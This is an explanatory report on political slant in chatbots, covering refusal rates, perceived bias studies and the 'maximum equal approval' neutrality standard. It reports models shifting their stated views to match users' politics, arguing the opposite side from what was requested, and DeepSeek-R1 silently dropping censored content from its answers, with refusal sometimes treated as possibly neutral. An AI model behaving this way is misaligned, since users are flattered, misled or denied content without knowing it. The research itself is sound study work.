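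Researchers who want a single measure can report it as a range instead of assuming that withheld views fall at the midpoint. Timoneda recalculated each slope twice, placing the withheld views at whichever end of the scale would lower it most, then at whichever end would raise it most. On abortion, GPT-5.5's slope stayed between 0.32 and 1.08, so its views shifted with its users' views whatever the few it withheld might have been. DeepSeek's slope could lie anywhere from −2.04 to 2.76, which is too wide a range to show whether its views shifted with its users' views or against them.

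A less extreme method assumes that changing the user's politics in one direction never makes the model less willing to give a view. The researcher removes the surplus views from the group that received more of them, first from the top of the scale and then from the bottom, and compares the groups each time. Under this assumption, DeepSeek's views for strongly liberal and strongly conservative users differed by at least 7.8 points out of 10. For Claude, the difference could be anything from −0.43 to 4.57, so it is unclear whether Claude changed its view to suit the user. However, it clearly gave some users a view far more often than others.

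### Answers that argue for the wrong side

A model can also accept a request and then write the opposite of what the user wanted. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested for this in a chapter of a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). They turned 50 news headlines from June 2025 into 264 opinion questions, such as whether Congress should preserve funding for public broadcasting. Four models then wrote a direct answer and a social media post for each side of every question.

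No model refused anything, and more than 90% of the direct answers took the requested side. The posts were less reliable:

| Model | Refused | Argued "no" when asked for a "yes" post | Argued "yes" when asked for a "no" post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 13% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 3% |

The four models had the same refusal rate, but two of them switched sides in more than a fifth of the "no" posts. GPT-4o classified the posts and agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so the lowest switching rates could be mostly classification errors. Such errors are less likely to explain why GPT-4o and DeepSeek switched so much more often than Gemini.

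Switching sides doesn't always show political slant. When asked to argue against the view that event organizers should always prioritize safety, DeepSeek argued for it, a position few people in either party would object to. A more suspicious case was a request for a post claiming that China was destabilizing the Middle East by supplying Iran with missile fuel materials. DeepSeek wrote instead that China strictly follows international law. To measure slant, researchers would need to compare how often a model switches sides on matched requests from the left and right. Greene and Shapiro instead grouped their results by topic, and they ran each request only once.

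*That Violates My Policies*, the full report from The Future of Free Speech, concludes that outright refusals have become rare, although Alibaba's Qwen still refused systematically. It suggests that models may be more cautious about social media posts than about abstract arguments because posts could reach a wider public. If so, a test made up only of requests for abstract arguments will miss much of this caution.

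### What DeepSeek left out

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for missing content in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had censored and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each one.

Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11%), keywords from the topic appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. Counting only error messages and blank replies would have missed six in seven of the cases Qiu and colleagues found.

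The 72 answers mostly concerned criticism of China's government or leaders, or calls for collective action. They were so far off topic that many users would have realized something was wrong. An answer that stays on topic but leaves out an important fact is harder to spot and to measure.

To look for smaller omissions, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and treated that model's output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers often lacked words from these expected answers, including "government", "data" and "transparency". On environmental and rural topics, R1 blocked nothing and never dropped all the keywords, but its answers still matched the expected ones less closely than on the comparison topics.

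This part of the evidence is weaker because two models can express the same reasoning in different words, and some of the missing words were bland, such as "dimension" and "core". The audit also dates from early 2025, so newer DeepSeek models may behave differently.

### Equal refusals, different opinions

The models in the Oversight Board's study refused opinion questions equally often for countries that allow criticism and countries that punish it, but the opinions they gave differed. They were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in the permissive countries, and more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the authorities in the restrictive ones.

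One of these results favors free countries, while the other appears to favor repressive ones. The models' reasoning helps explain the difference. Of 232 replies that advised against protest in restrictive countries, 133 (57%) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive countries. Many of the replies about restrictive countries may have been warnings to the user rather than endorsements of the government. The Board's scoring counted them all as favorable to the authorities, so even a one-word answer can be hard to score for slant.

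Grok 4 Fast shows why equal refusal rates can mislead. It almost never refused to give an opinion, yet it contributed to the gap in support because nearly all the authorities it recommended supporting were in permissive countries. Preferring elected governments may well be reasonable, but it is still a preference, and a count of refusals would not reveal it.

The two DeepSeek models almost never refused to give an opinion. Whenever they answered the question about protesting against the Chinese authorities, they said there was no good reason to protest. DeepSeek-R1 gave favorable opinions of China's authorities in the vast majority of cases, but of Turkey's in only 2%.

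Refusals affect these results too, because only models that gave opinions could contribute to them. The Board cautions that the models that refused least had the most influence on the averages. The results therefore describe the opinions of those models and provide little evidence about a model such as Claude Opus 4, which rarely gave an opinion.

### Would users notice?

A user who asks for a post against public broadcasting and gets one in favor will probably notice, but it is less certain that people notice a missing argument.

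*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which paid online workers rated short answers to questions. One experiment varied how many viewpoints an answer covered and how evenly it covered them. Another added factual errors and changed or removed the sources. Workers were better at noticing missing or unbalanced viewpoints than factual errors, which they generally failed to recognize. A missing or invalid source did not make them less confident in an answer.

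This suggests that people can detect one-sidedness, but the test made it easier than usual. Łajewska and colleagues planted obvious flaws and expect real ones to be harder to find. They also asked workers directly whether each answer was balanced, which someone reading a chatbot's reply may never think to ask. In one example, an answer about Watergate and President Nixon's legacy dwelt on the damage and only briefly mentioned his achievements. Readers could learn from even that brief mention that there was another side, but if an answer leaves out the other side completely, they have to know about it already to notice that it is missing.

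Some readers of political answers object to omissions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), readers complained about answers that focused on one group while neglecting others, and about answers that failed to address the question. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which AI summaries of social media discussions led users to see polarized threads as balanced. Those users may have relied on the summary to judge how divided the discussion was.

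Even a careful reader can't detect unequal treatment from one conversation. A strongly liberal user who got Mistral's view on abortion could not have known that it withheld its view in 91% of its replies to strongly conservative users.

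## How users rate the slant of political answers

Two large American studies have had thousands of people judge the same political answers, which can show which way each model seems to lean. One asked which answers looked biased, and the other asked people on opposite sides of an issue whether they approved of an answer. Neither study set out to rate refusals, but refusals could score very differently under the two methods.

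### Comparing anonymous answers

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study that Hall ran with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans. Hall told Harrison that the political quizzes other researchers give to models don't resemble real use. His team tried to write questions people might ask, and added some that respondents suggested.

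Raters compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They picked the more biased answer, or said both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias, Grimmer told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The study collected 180,126 judgements, or 18 per person.

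Fox Business gives detailed results for two of the models. Negative scores mean a slant towards the Democrats.

| Model | Average slant | Topics seen as leaning left | Topics seen as leaning right | Topics with no slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

An average near zero can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, 0 for none and +1 for a Republican slant. A model would score −0.02 if 98% of raters saw no slant and 2% saw a Democratic one. It would get the same score if 41% saw a Democratic slant, 39% saw a Republican one and only 20% saw none.

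When the researchers combined each company's models, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant to the left, four times as strong as Google's. Elon Musk's xAI came second in ratings by both Democrats and Republicans, and its model Grok came first in a later round that year. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats' agreement that the models lean left is more persuasive, because they have little reason to complain about answers that favor their own views.

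These ratings measure perceived slant in particular answers, which is narrower than perceived neutrality. Raters didn't know when they were reading Grok, so Musk's reputation could not affect their judgement the way it might affect an ordinary user's. The ratings also cover only the topics in the study. DeepSeek looked close to neutral on American politics, but Qiu and colleagues found that it left out criticism of China's government.

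### Asking the models to be neutral

Hall and his coauthors also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Raters found these answers less slanted and of higher quality. They also said they were more likely to trust the answers and to consider using the model. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant especially among Republicans, who had originally seen the most slant.

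Harrison gives two answers to the death penalty question as examples. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that executions allow no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and users saw the answer as left-leaning. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus.

The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Those words could appear in a balanced answer, like Google's, or in a hedge that gives no arguments. The result therefore doesn't show that readers would see a bare "this is a complex issue", let alone a refusal, as neutral.

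Hall contrasts this approach with earlier research that measured which tasks models refuse. Neither his account nor Harrison's describes a separate score for refusals. If a refusal appeared in a pair, raters could reasonably have called it unbiased because it contained no political argument. Enough refusals could then move a model's average towards zero, as happens when researchers score refusals at the midpoint of a political scale.

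Models were not good substitutes for human raters. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally on request but couldn't assess bias the way the respondents did. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall criticizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests on this basis, since both use a model as the grader. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves.

#### Do people want answers that favor their side?

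In the same essay, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the quality of answers scored as unslanted much higher than that of answers scored as slanted. Partisans rated answers that leaned their way more highly than other people did, but still preferred unslanted ones.

This comparison can't show how much of the preference is due to neutrality. Unslanted answers may also have been more thorough, and people may be less likely to notice bias in an answer they like. The neutrality instruction is better evidence because the researchers used it to change the answers, although it may have changed more than their slant.

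#### Default answers and personal ones

The study used each model's default answers, which may differ from what a regular user gets. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. Participants asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side).

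With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. ChatGPT made outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

These results are preliminary and the shift is small, but its direction may make it hard for users to notice. A Democrat who gets a slightly Democratic answer may just think it is a good one. Raters who all see the same default answer can't detect this kind of slant.

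### Maximum equal approval

Asking only about slant has another weakness, which is that an answer can be free of slant and still be useless to everyone. In May 2026, Jonathan Stray and colleagues, most of them at UC Berkeley, proposed a stricter standard in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They consider an answer to a contested question neutral if the two sides approve of it equally and as strongly as possible, a standard they call maximum equal approval. Finding such an answer takes three steps:

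1. Measure how much people on each side of the issue approve of each answer.
2. Discard an answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain make up what economists call the Pareto frontier.
3. From the frontier, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides.

If *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) are the two sides' approval of an answer *y*, the last step picks the *y* on the frontier that minimizes |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|. Here is an example with invented scores from 0 to 1:

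| Reply | Approval from side A | Approval from side B | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| Argument for side A | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Answer leaning towards A | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 | Yes |

The refusal has the smallest gap, so it would rank first on a test of slant alone. But both sides prefer the balanced answer, so step 2 eliminates the refusal and step 3 selects the balanced answer. When Stray and colleagues compare their method with that of Hall's team, they likewise point out that a reply such as a refusal can have no slant and still fail to maximize approval.

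Under this definition, a refusal can count as neutral. If both sides gave the refusal 0.70, it would outscore the balanced answer and count as the most neutral reply. Stray and colleagues accept that refusing a controversial question may be a valid form of neutrality. Under their standard, it is an empirical question whether people on both sides would be satisfied with a refusal.

Minimizing the gap can also mean choosing a less popular answer. Suppose the frontier contains one answer with scores of 0.80 and 0.60 and another with 0.55 and 0.65. The rule picks the second because its gap is smaller, although the least satisfied side would be happier with the first. Stray and colleagues got nearly the same results with two other rules, one based on the ratio of the scores and one that maximizes the lower score.

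### Testing the standard on 20 issues

To test the standard, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they took about ten questions from Reddit posts. Some questions were neutral and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

Each question got eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer that condensed each argument into one short paragraph.

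The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they said how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

The table shows average approval from the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue. The last column counts the issues on which each kind of answer, of the eight tested, came closest to maximum equal approval.

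| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

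These scores are on an agreement scale and aren't percentages of people. A score of 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so even the balanced answer averages a little below "agree". Still, every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

Of the five models, GPT had the largest gap between liberal and conservative ratings of its default answers, and liberals liked those answers better than the balanced ones. GPT also wrote the balanced answers when asked to, and both sides liked them about equally, so its default lean can't be due to an inability to present the conservative case.

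#### Grok's small gap

The average gap between the two sides was only 0.01 for both Grok's default answers and the balanced ones, so by that measure alone they were equally neutral. But both sides liked Grok's answers less. Grok's answers reached the Pareto frontier on one of the 20 issues, compared with 17 for the balanced answers.

Grok's average also hides opposite leans on different issues. Its answers appealed more to the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and more to the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. A user who asked about only one of these issues could reasonably see Grok as liberal or conservative, depending on the issue.

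#### What balance costs

People gave the highest approval to answers that argued for their own side, but they approved of balanced answers only slightly less. Approval was about 8% lower for balanced answers, falling from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2%. A company that made its chatbot balanced might therefore lose few partisan users.

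The drop in approval was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the argument on their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

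Answers to loaded questions also got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, even though participants were rating answers to someone else's question. A study that uses only neutral questions may therefore overestimate how much users who ask loaded questions would approve of a model's answers.

Ratings on all seven statements were correlated. People who approved of an answer also tended to call it fair, say it included their view, trust the AI and want to use it again. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence of a single underlying attitude. If so, such ratings would do little to distinguish annoyance at a refusal from suspicion of bias.

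### What readers praised and criticized

Participants also explained what they liked or disliked about each answer. Stray and colleagues analyzed comments from people whose average rating of an answer was at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. They used a language model to suggest common reasons, edited the list by hand, and had another model check each comment against it. Below, percentages for praise are shares of the comments on answers people liked, and percentages for complaints are shares of the comments on answers they disliked.

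| Reason | Default answers | One-sided arguments | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: engages with a controversial topic instead of refusing | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| Praise: takes a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| Praise: presents both sides evenly | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Complaint: gives only one side | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Complaint: fails to answer the question | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Complaint: creates a false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

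Some readers value a model's willingness to engage, but they praised it most often in the one-sided arguments, the most slanted answers in the study. Praise for taking a stance was also most common there. One participant liked that Grok's answer on gun control "immediately stated it's answer without trying to sugar-coat it", which praises its directness but doesn't imply that the participant thought Grok was neutral.

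This evidence about refusals is indirect. The researchers never told a model to refuse, so readers had no refusal to compare with the answer. Some may have had other chatbots in mind. Others may have been glad that the answer addressed the topic directly, and the sorting model could have put both reactions in the same category.

Complaints about false balance were about equally rare for balanced and default answers, at roughly 0.4% of the ratings for each. They made up a larger share of the complaints about balanced answers (10%, compared with 6% for default answers), but people strongly disliked fewer of the balanced answers (4%, compared with 7%). People who gave middling scores may have had the same objection, but the analysis left out their comments.

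By the same calculation, about 7% of all ratings of default answers included both strong approval and praise for taking a stance, compared with about 4% for balanced answers. So balance seems to disappoint some people who want a verdict, but more people praised even-handedness. Their ratings make up about 28% of all ratings of balanced answers.

### When a fair or accurate answer looks slanted

Almost half of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer complained that it was one-sided, although it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. Some may have been right, since one paragraph can be weaker than the other. But psychologists have often found that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them, a pattern called the hostile media effect. Perceived slant therefore depends partly on the reader. Westwood made a similar point at a 2025 workshop at the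 Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, calling political neutrality "a moving target" because perceptions vary with the user's ideology and the topic.

An accurate answer can also look slanted because the evidence favors one side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses tariffs as an example. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it proudly. A model that reports this evidence now sounds left-leaning because the party has since changed its position.

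The post responded to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), in which the Washington Post ran its own test, modelled on the work of Hall's team. The newspaper classified the arguments in each answer instead of asking readers how slanted the answer seemed. It also limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second side.

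The LessWrong author repeated the test with fewer restrictions, then removed questions on which one position had little support even in its own party. One removed question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
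| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions removed as well | 15.8% | 0% |

The choice of questions and length limits can therefore produce most of the apparent bias. Some of the slant Hall's raters saw could have a similar cause if their questions also set a mainstream position against one that few conservatives hold.

But some lean remained. When the author had two AI models look for subtler preferences in the final set of answers, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left's arguments, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Stray and colleagues' ratings of earlier versions also showed a larger gap between the two sides for GPT than for Claude. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the newspaper found GPT-5.5 the most skewed model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave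 both perspectives in 93% of cases. A year earlier, Hall's raters had also rated OpenAI as more slanted than Google. Perceptions of slant seem to reflect real differences in the answers, even if they don't measure them exactly.

Readers can also miss a slant that is there, so a low score for perceived slant may just mean that the slant was subtle. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* that framing in AI-written summaries of history could shift readers' opinions even when the facts were accurate.

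#### How the researchers reply

Hall's main reply is that many political questions have no correct answer to measure bias against. People can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most. He argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that on such questions, users' trust in AI depends on what they perceive. He also notes that Democrats saw a left-wing slant too, so partisanship can't fully explain the perceptions.

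When OpenAI responded to the study by citing its rules on objectivity, the researchers told Fox Business that they were assessing how users perceive models, not what companies intend. They also defended asking users about slant directly, because a "like" button records whether a user was pleased but not whether slant affected that reaction.

This defense works well for the death penalty but less well for tariffs, another of the study's topics, because whether tariffs raise prices is a factual question, even if whether to impose them is not. Hall treats neutrality and truth as separate goals, but he conceded to Harrison that some facts and principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and that neutrality is "not a panacea". He also accepts that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant.

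Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of policy and values for similar reasons, but they don't think facts and values can be fully separated. People with different values trust different sources, and learning what a policy does can change what someone wants. They also reject the idea that a neutral AI should never persuade anyone, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

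Stray and colleagues expect maximum equal approval to favor accuracy in practice, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side and to weak arguments for their own. But the rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an accurate answer about the harm tariffs do scores 0.75 with opponents of tariffs and 0.55 with supporters, while a vaguer answer scores 0.66 and 0.65. Both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the vaguer one. They leave the question of how often accuracy and equal approval conflict to future research.

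Stray and colleagues suggest counting a position as a side when enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible its arguments are. They acknowledge that this could spread harmful ideas, but argue that excluding a large faction is usually worse, with exceptions such as incitement to imminent violence. Critics may object that treating two sides equally favors whichever already has more power. The researchers reply that equal weight often helps the smaller side, and that people disagree about who holds the power.

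Hall's team planned to test questions with clear factual answers next. Hall told Harrison that users might perceive even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" as bias. If he is right, answering bluntly and accurately could make a model seem less neutral.

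## Whether the models that refuse least are seen as least slanted

In 2025, the most permissive of the large American companies got some of the worst ratings for slant. This suggests that a low refusal rate is not a good sign of neutrality.

Comparing companies can show whether it is sound to infer neutrality from an absence of refusals, but not whether users make that inference. Raters in both large studies saw single anonymous answers, so they could not notice a pattern of refusals and had no reason to think about Elon Musk.

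### The 2025 ratings

In April 2025, Grok 3 answered 96.2% of SpeechMap's prompts, compared with an average of 71.3% for all models, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. A month later, Harrison reported ratings that ranked xAI's models as the second most left-slanted among those of eight companies.

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer repeated the ratings with the major models released by late summer. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that raters now saw Grok as the most left-leaning, and that Gemini was the only major model they did not see as noticeably left-leaning. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models whose ratings Hall breaks down by party. Grok's result surprised Hall, so he asked it a few policy questions himself, and it again took left-leaning positions.

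The table sets these ratings beside two rankings of how willing each company's models were to handle contentious requests.

| Company | SpeechMap rank, late 2025 | The Future of Free Speech rank, October 2025 | Perceived slant, May 2025 | Perceived slant, late summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1st of 19 | 1st of 8 | Second most left-leaning | Most left-leaning |
| Google | 7th of 19 | 4th of 8 | Close to neutral | Not noticeably left-leaning |
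| OpenAI | 16th of 19 | 2nd of 8 | Most left-leaning | Noticeably left-leaning |
| DeepSeek | – | Among the bottom two | Close to neutral | – |

xAI is the clearest counterexample, since it led both rankings and still did badly on slant. DeepSeek is a counterexample in the other direction. Its model was among the most restrictive, but American raters saw its answers on American politics as close to neutral.

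OpenAI's results could support either side of the argument. Its models refused a lot on SpeechMap and raters found them slanted, which fits the simple claim that the models that refuse least are seen as least slanted. But GPT-5 came second for openness in The Future of Free Speech's ranking, which makes OpenAI another permissive company whose answers are seen as slanted. The two projects used different prompts, and The Future of Free Speech ranked only one model from each company.

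Anthropic's test from November 2025 avoids this problem because it measured refusals and even-handedness on the same prompts. Grok 4, which refused almost nothing, scored 96% for even-handedness, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which refused 3% and 5%, scored 94% and 95%. Llama 4, which refused 9%, scored 66%. Even-handedness hardly varied with the refusal rate among the first three models, so the apparent link between refusing more and being less even-handed depends entirely on Llama. A Claude model graded the responses, so these scores are not evidence of what people perceive.

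### How often Google's models refuse

Google's recent rankings suggest that it doesn't refuse more than most companies, so frequent refusals probably don't explain why it looks neutral. In 2024, Gizmodo gave 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots, and Gemini refused half of them, Quartz reported. But by late 2025, Google was in the upper half of SpeechMap's ranking, and in the 2026 update it was third, though these are ranks rather than refusal rates.

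Political quizzes give the opposite impression. The Brookings researchers used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. Gemini consistently refused to answer, replying that as an AI it had no political beliefs.

Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an answer, always noting how complex the debate was. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused much more often. When it did choose, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted.

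The difference between Gemini's quiz results and its SpeechMap rank probably comes from the task, because quiz questions are about the model's own preferences. The task also explained the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's test. Brookings also used the free version of Gemini, which may have had different filters from the models SpeechMap tested.

Hall's questions were about policies, not the model's preferences, so Google's good ratings probably come more from balanced answers than from refusals. Google was neither especially permissive nor especially restrictive on the tasks closest to those questions, so xAI is the main evidence against the claim that the models that refuse least are seen as least slanted.

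### The same questions in 2026

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six newer models 30 of the questions from Hall's study. A reporter sorted each answer by whether it gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check for consistency, the newspaper asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model sort those answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's on 98% of them, according to Schaul.

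GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on 24 questions, both sides on five and only a right-leaning argument on one. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments on 13 and both sides on 17. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments on two and both sides on 28. Each model's figures add up to 30, so none of the three refused a question, yet the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments ranged from 7% to 80%.

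A model can cover both sides without being neutral. A reader of *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* pointed out that a model could always mention both sides and then always choose the left-wing policy. Covering both sides can also look odd. The Decoder notes that only Gemini offered an argument for using the military to conquer territory, which was that doing so could strengthen the US economy.

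Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the results. Anthropic said that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. Its second objection is fair, since longer answers were much less one-sided in the LessWrong replication.

The replication also raises a problem for the 2025 ratings. The Post had copied its instructions from Hall's study, changing only the length of the answers. When the LessWrong author tested the instructions one by one, "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to make answers more one-sided than the instruction about reading level did, perhaps because people usually write essays to argue for something. The difference was within the margin of error. If it is real, Hall's raters may also have seen answers that were more one-sided than users normally get.

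#### Refusals beside slant in 2026

The next table compares refusal rates with two measures of slant. The refusal rates come from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The approval gaps come from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, in which liberals approved of each model's default answers more than conservatives did. Model versions are matched as closely as the published results allow.

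| Company | Refusal rate | Only left-leaning arguments, Post test | Approval gap, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1% (GPT-5.5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 0.12 (GPT-5.4) |
| Anthropic | 3% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.06 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| xAI | 10% (Grok 4.3) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 0.01 (Grok 4.1) |
| Google | – | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.07 (Gemini 3 Flash) |

Among the three companies with a refusal rate, those that refused more had less slant on both measures. This is the opposite of the claim that the models that refuse least are seen as least slanted, but three companies would fall into that exact order by chance one time in six.

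A different count of refusals changes the result. SpeechMap's late-2025 ranking puts xAI first for willingness to answer, followed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their approval gaps, in the same order, are 0.01, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.06. The rank correlation is 0.4, where 1 would mean that companies that refused less always had smaller gaps. That gives the simple claim some support, but 9 of the 24 possible orderings of the four gaps would produce a correlation at least that high, so a random ordering would do so 37.5% of the time.

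Adding more companies would reduce the influence of chance, but each company would still choose its own training data, instructions and policies, any of which could affect both refusals and slant. The prompts used for the approval ratings also differ from SpeechMap's.

Timoneda's conversations about abortion can be compared with the Post's test using more closely matched model versions. GPT-5.5 gave a view far more often than Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.8, and was also the most one-sided in the Post's test. But the two results partly overlap by definition, because Timoneda counted balanced answers as withheld views.

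#### Grok's changing lean

Grok's approval gap of 0.01 between liberals and conservatives is the result that looks most like support for the idea that permissive models are seen as neutral. But the gap was small because liberals liked Grok's answers less than those of the other four models. Conservatives approved of Grok's answers no more than they did of GPT's.

Other tests conflict even on which way Grok leans. Hall's raters saw it as the most left-leaning model in 2025. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. In the Brookings quizzes, it scored further right on the Political Compass Test than in earlier research, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

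Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while biased answers from the other three leaned left. Grok's readiness to answer did not guarantee accuracy either. It made the most factual errors about elections, with at least one in nearly 52% of its answers, compared with nearly 36% for all four chatbots together.

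Some of the disagreement must come from changes between versions of Grok, and some from the choice of topics. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, matching Musk's public stance. The Decoder suspects that someone adjusted the model on particular topics. If so, a test's result will depend on how many of those topics it includes.

The length of the conversation matters too. The company Vetto had a simulated user hold conversations of 26 to 30 messages with each model, and a panel of four models judged whether it had stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test of 30-word answers but the least neutral of the five in Vetto's. Vetto designed its conversations to put pressure on the models. A model that gives a balanced first answer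 and then yields to the user could do well in the Post's test and badly in Vetto's, and nobody could tell from ratings of single answers that it yields.

### What people think of the brands

Ordinary users know which chatbot they are using, so its reputation may affect their judgement before they read its answers. There seems to be no published survey of which named chatbots people find biased or honest. The nearest substitutes measure satisfaction, preference and use.

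The American Customer Satisfaction Index gave Gemini 76 out of 100, Copilot 74, ChatGPT and Claude 73, and Grok and Perplexity 71, according to CNET's *AI Trusted Less Than Social Media and Airlines, With Grok Placing Last*. The top and bottom of this ranking resemble the blind ratings from late summer 2025, in which Gemini did best and Grok worst. But only five points separate first place from last, and satisfaction is weak evidence of perceived neutrality. TikTok scored 77, and few people would call it more neutral than Gemini on that basis.

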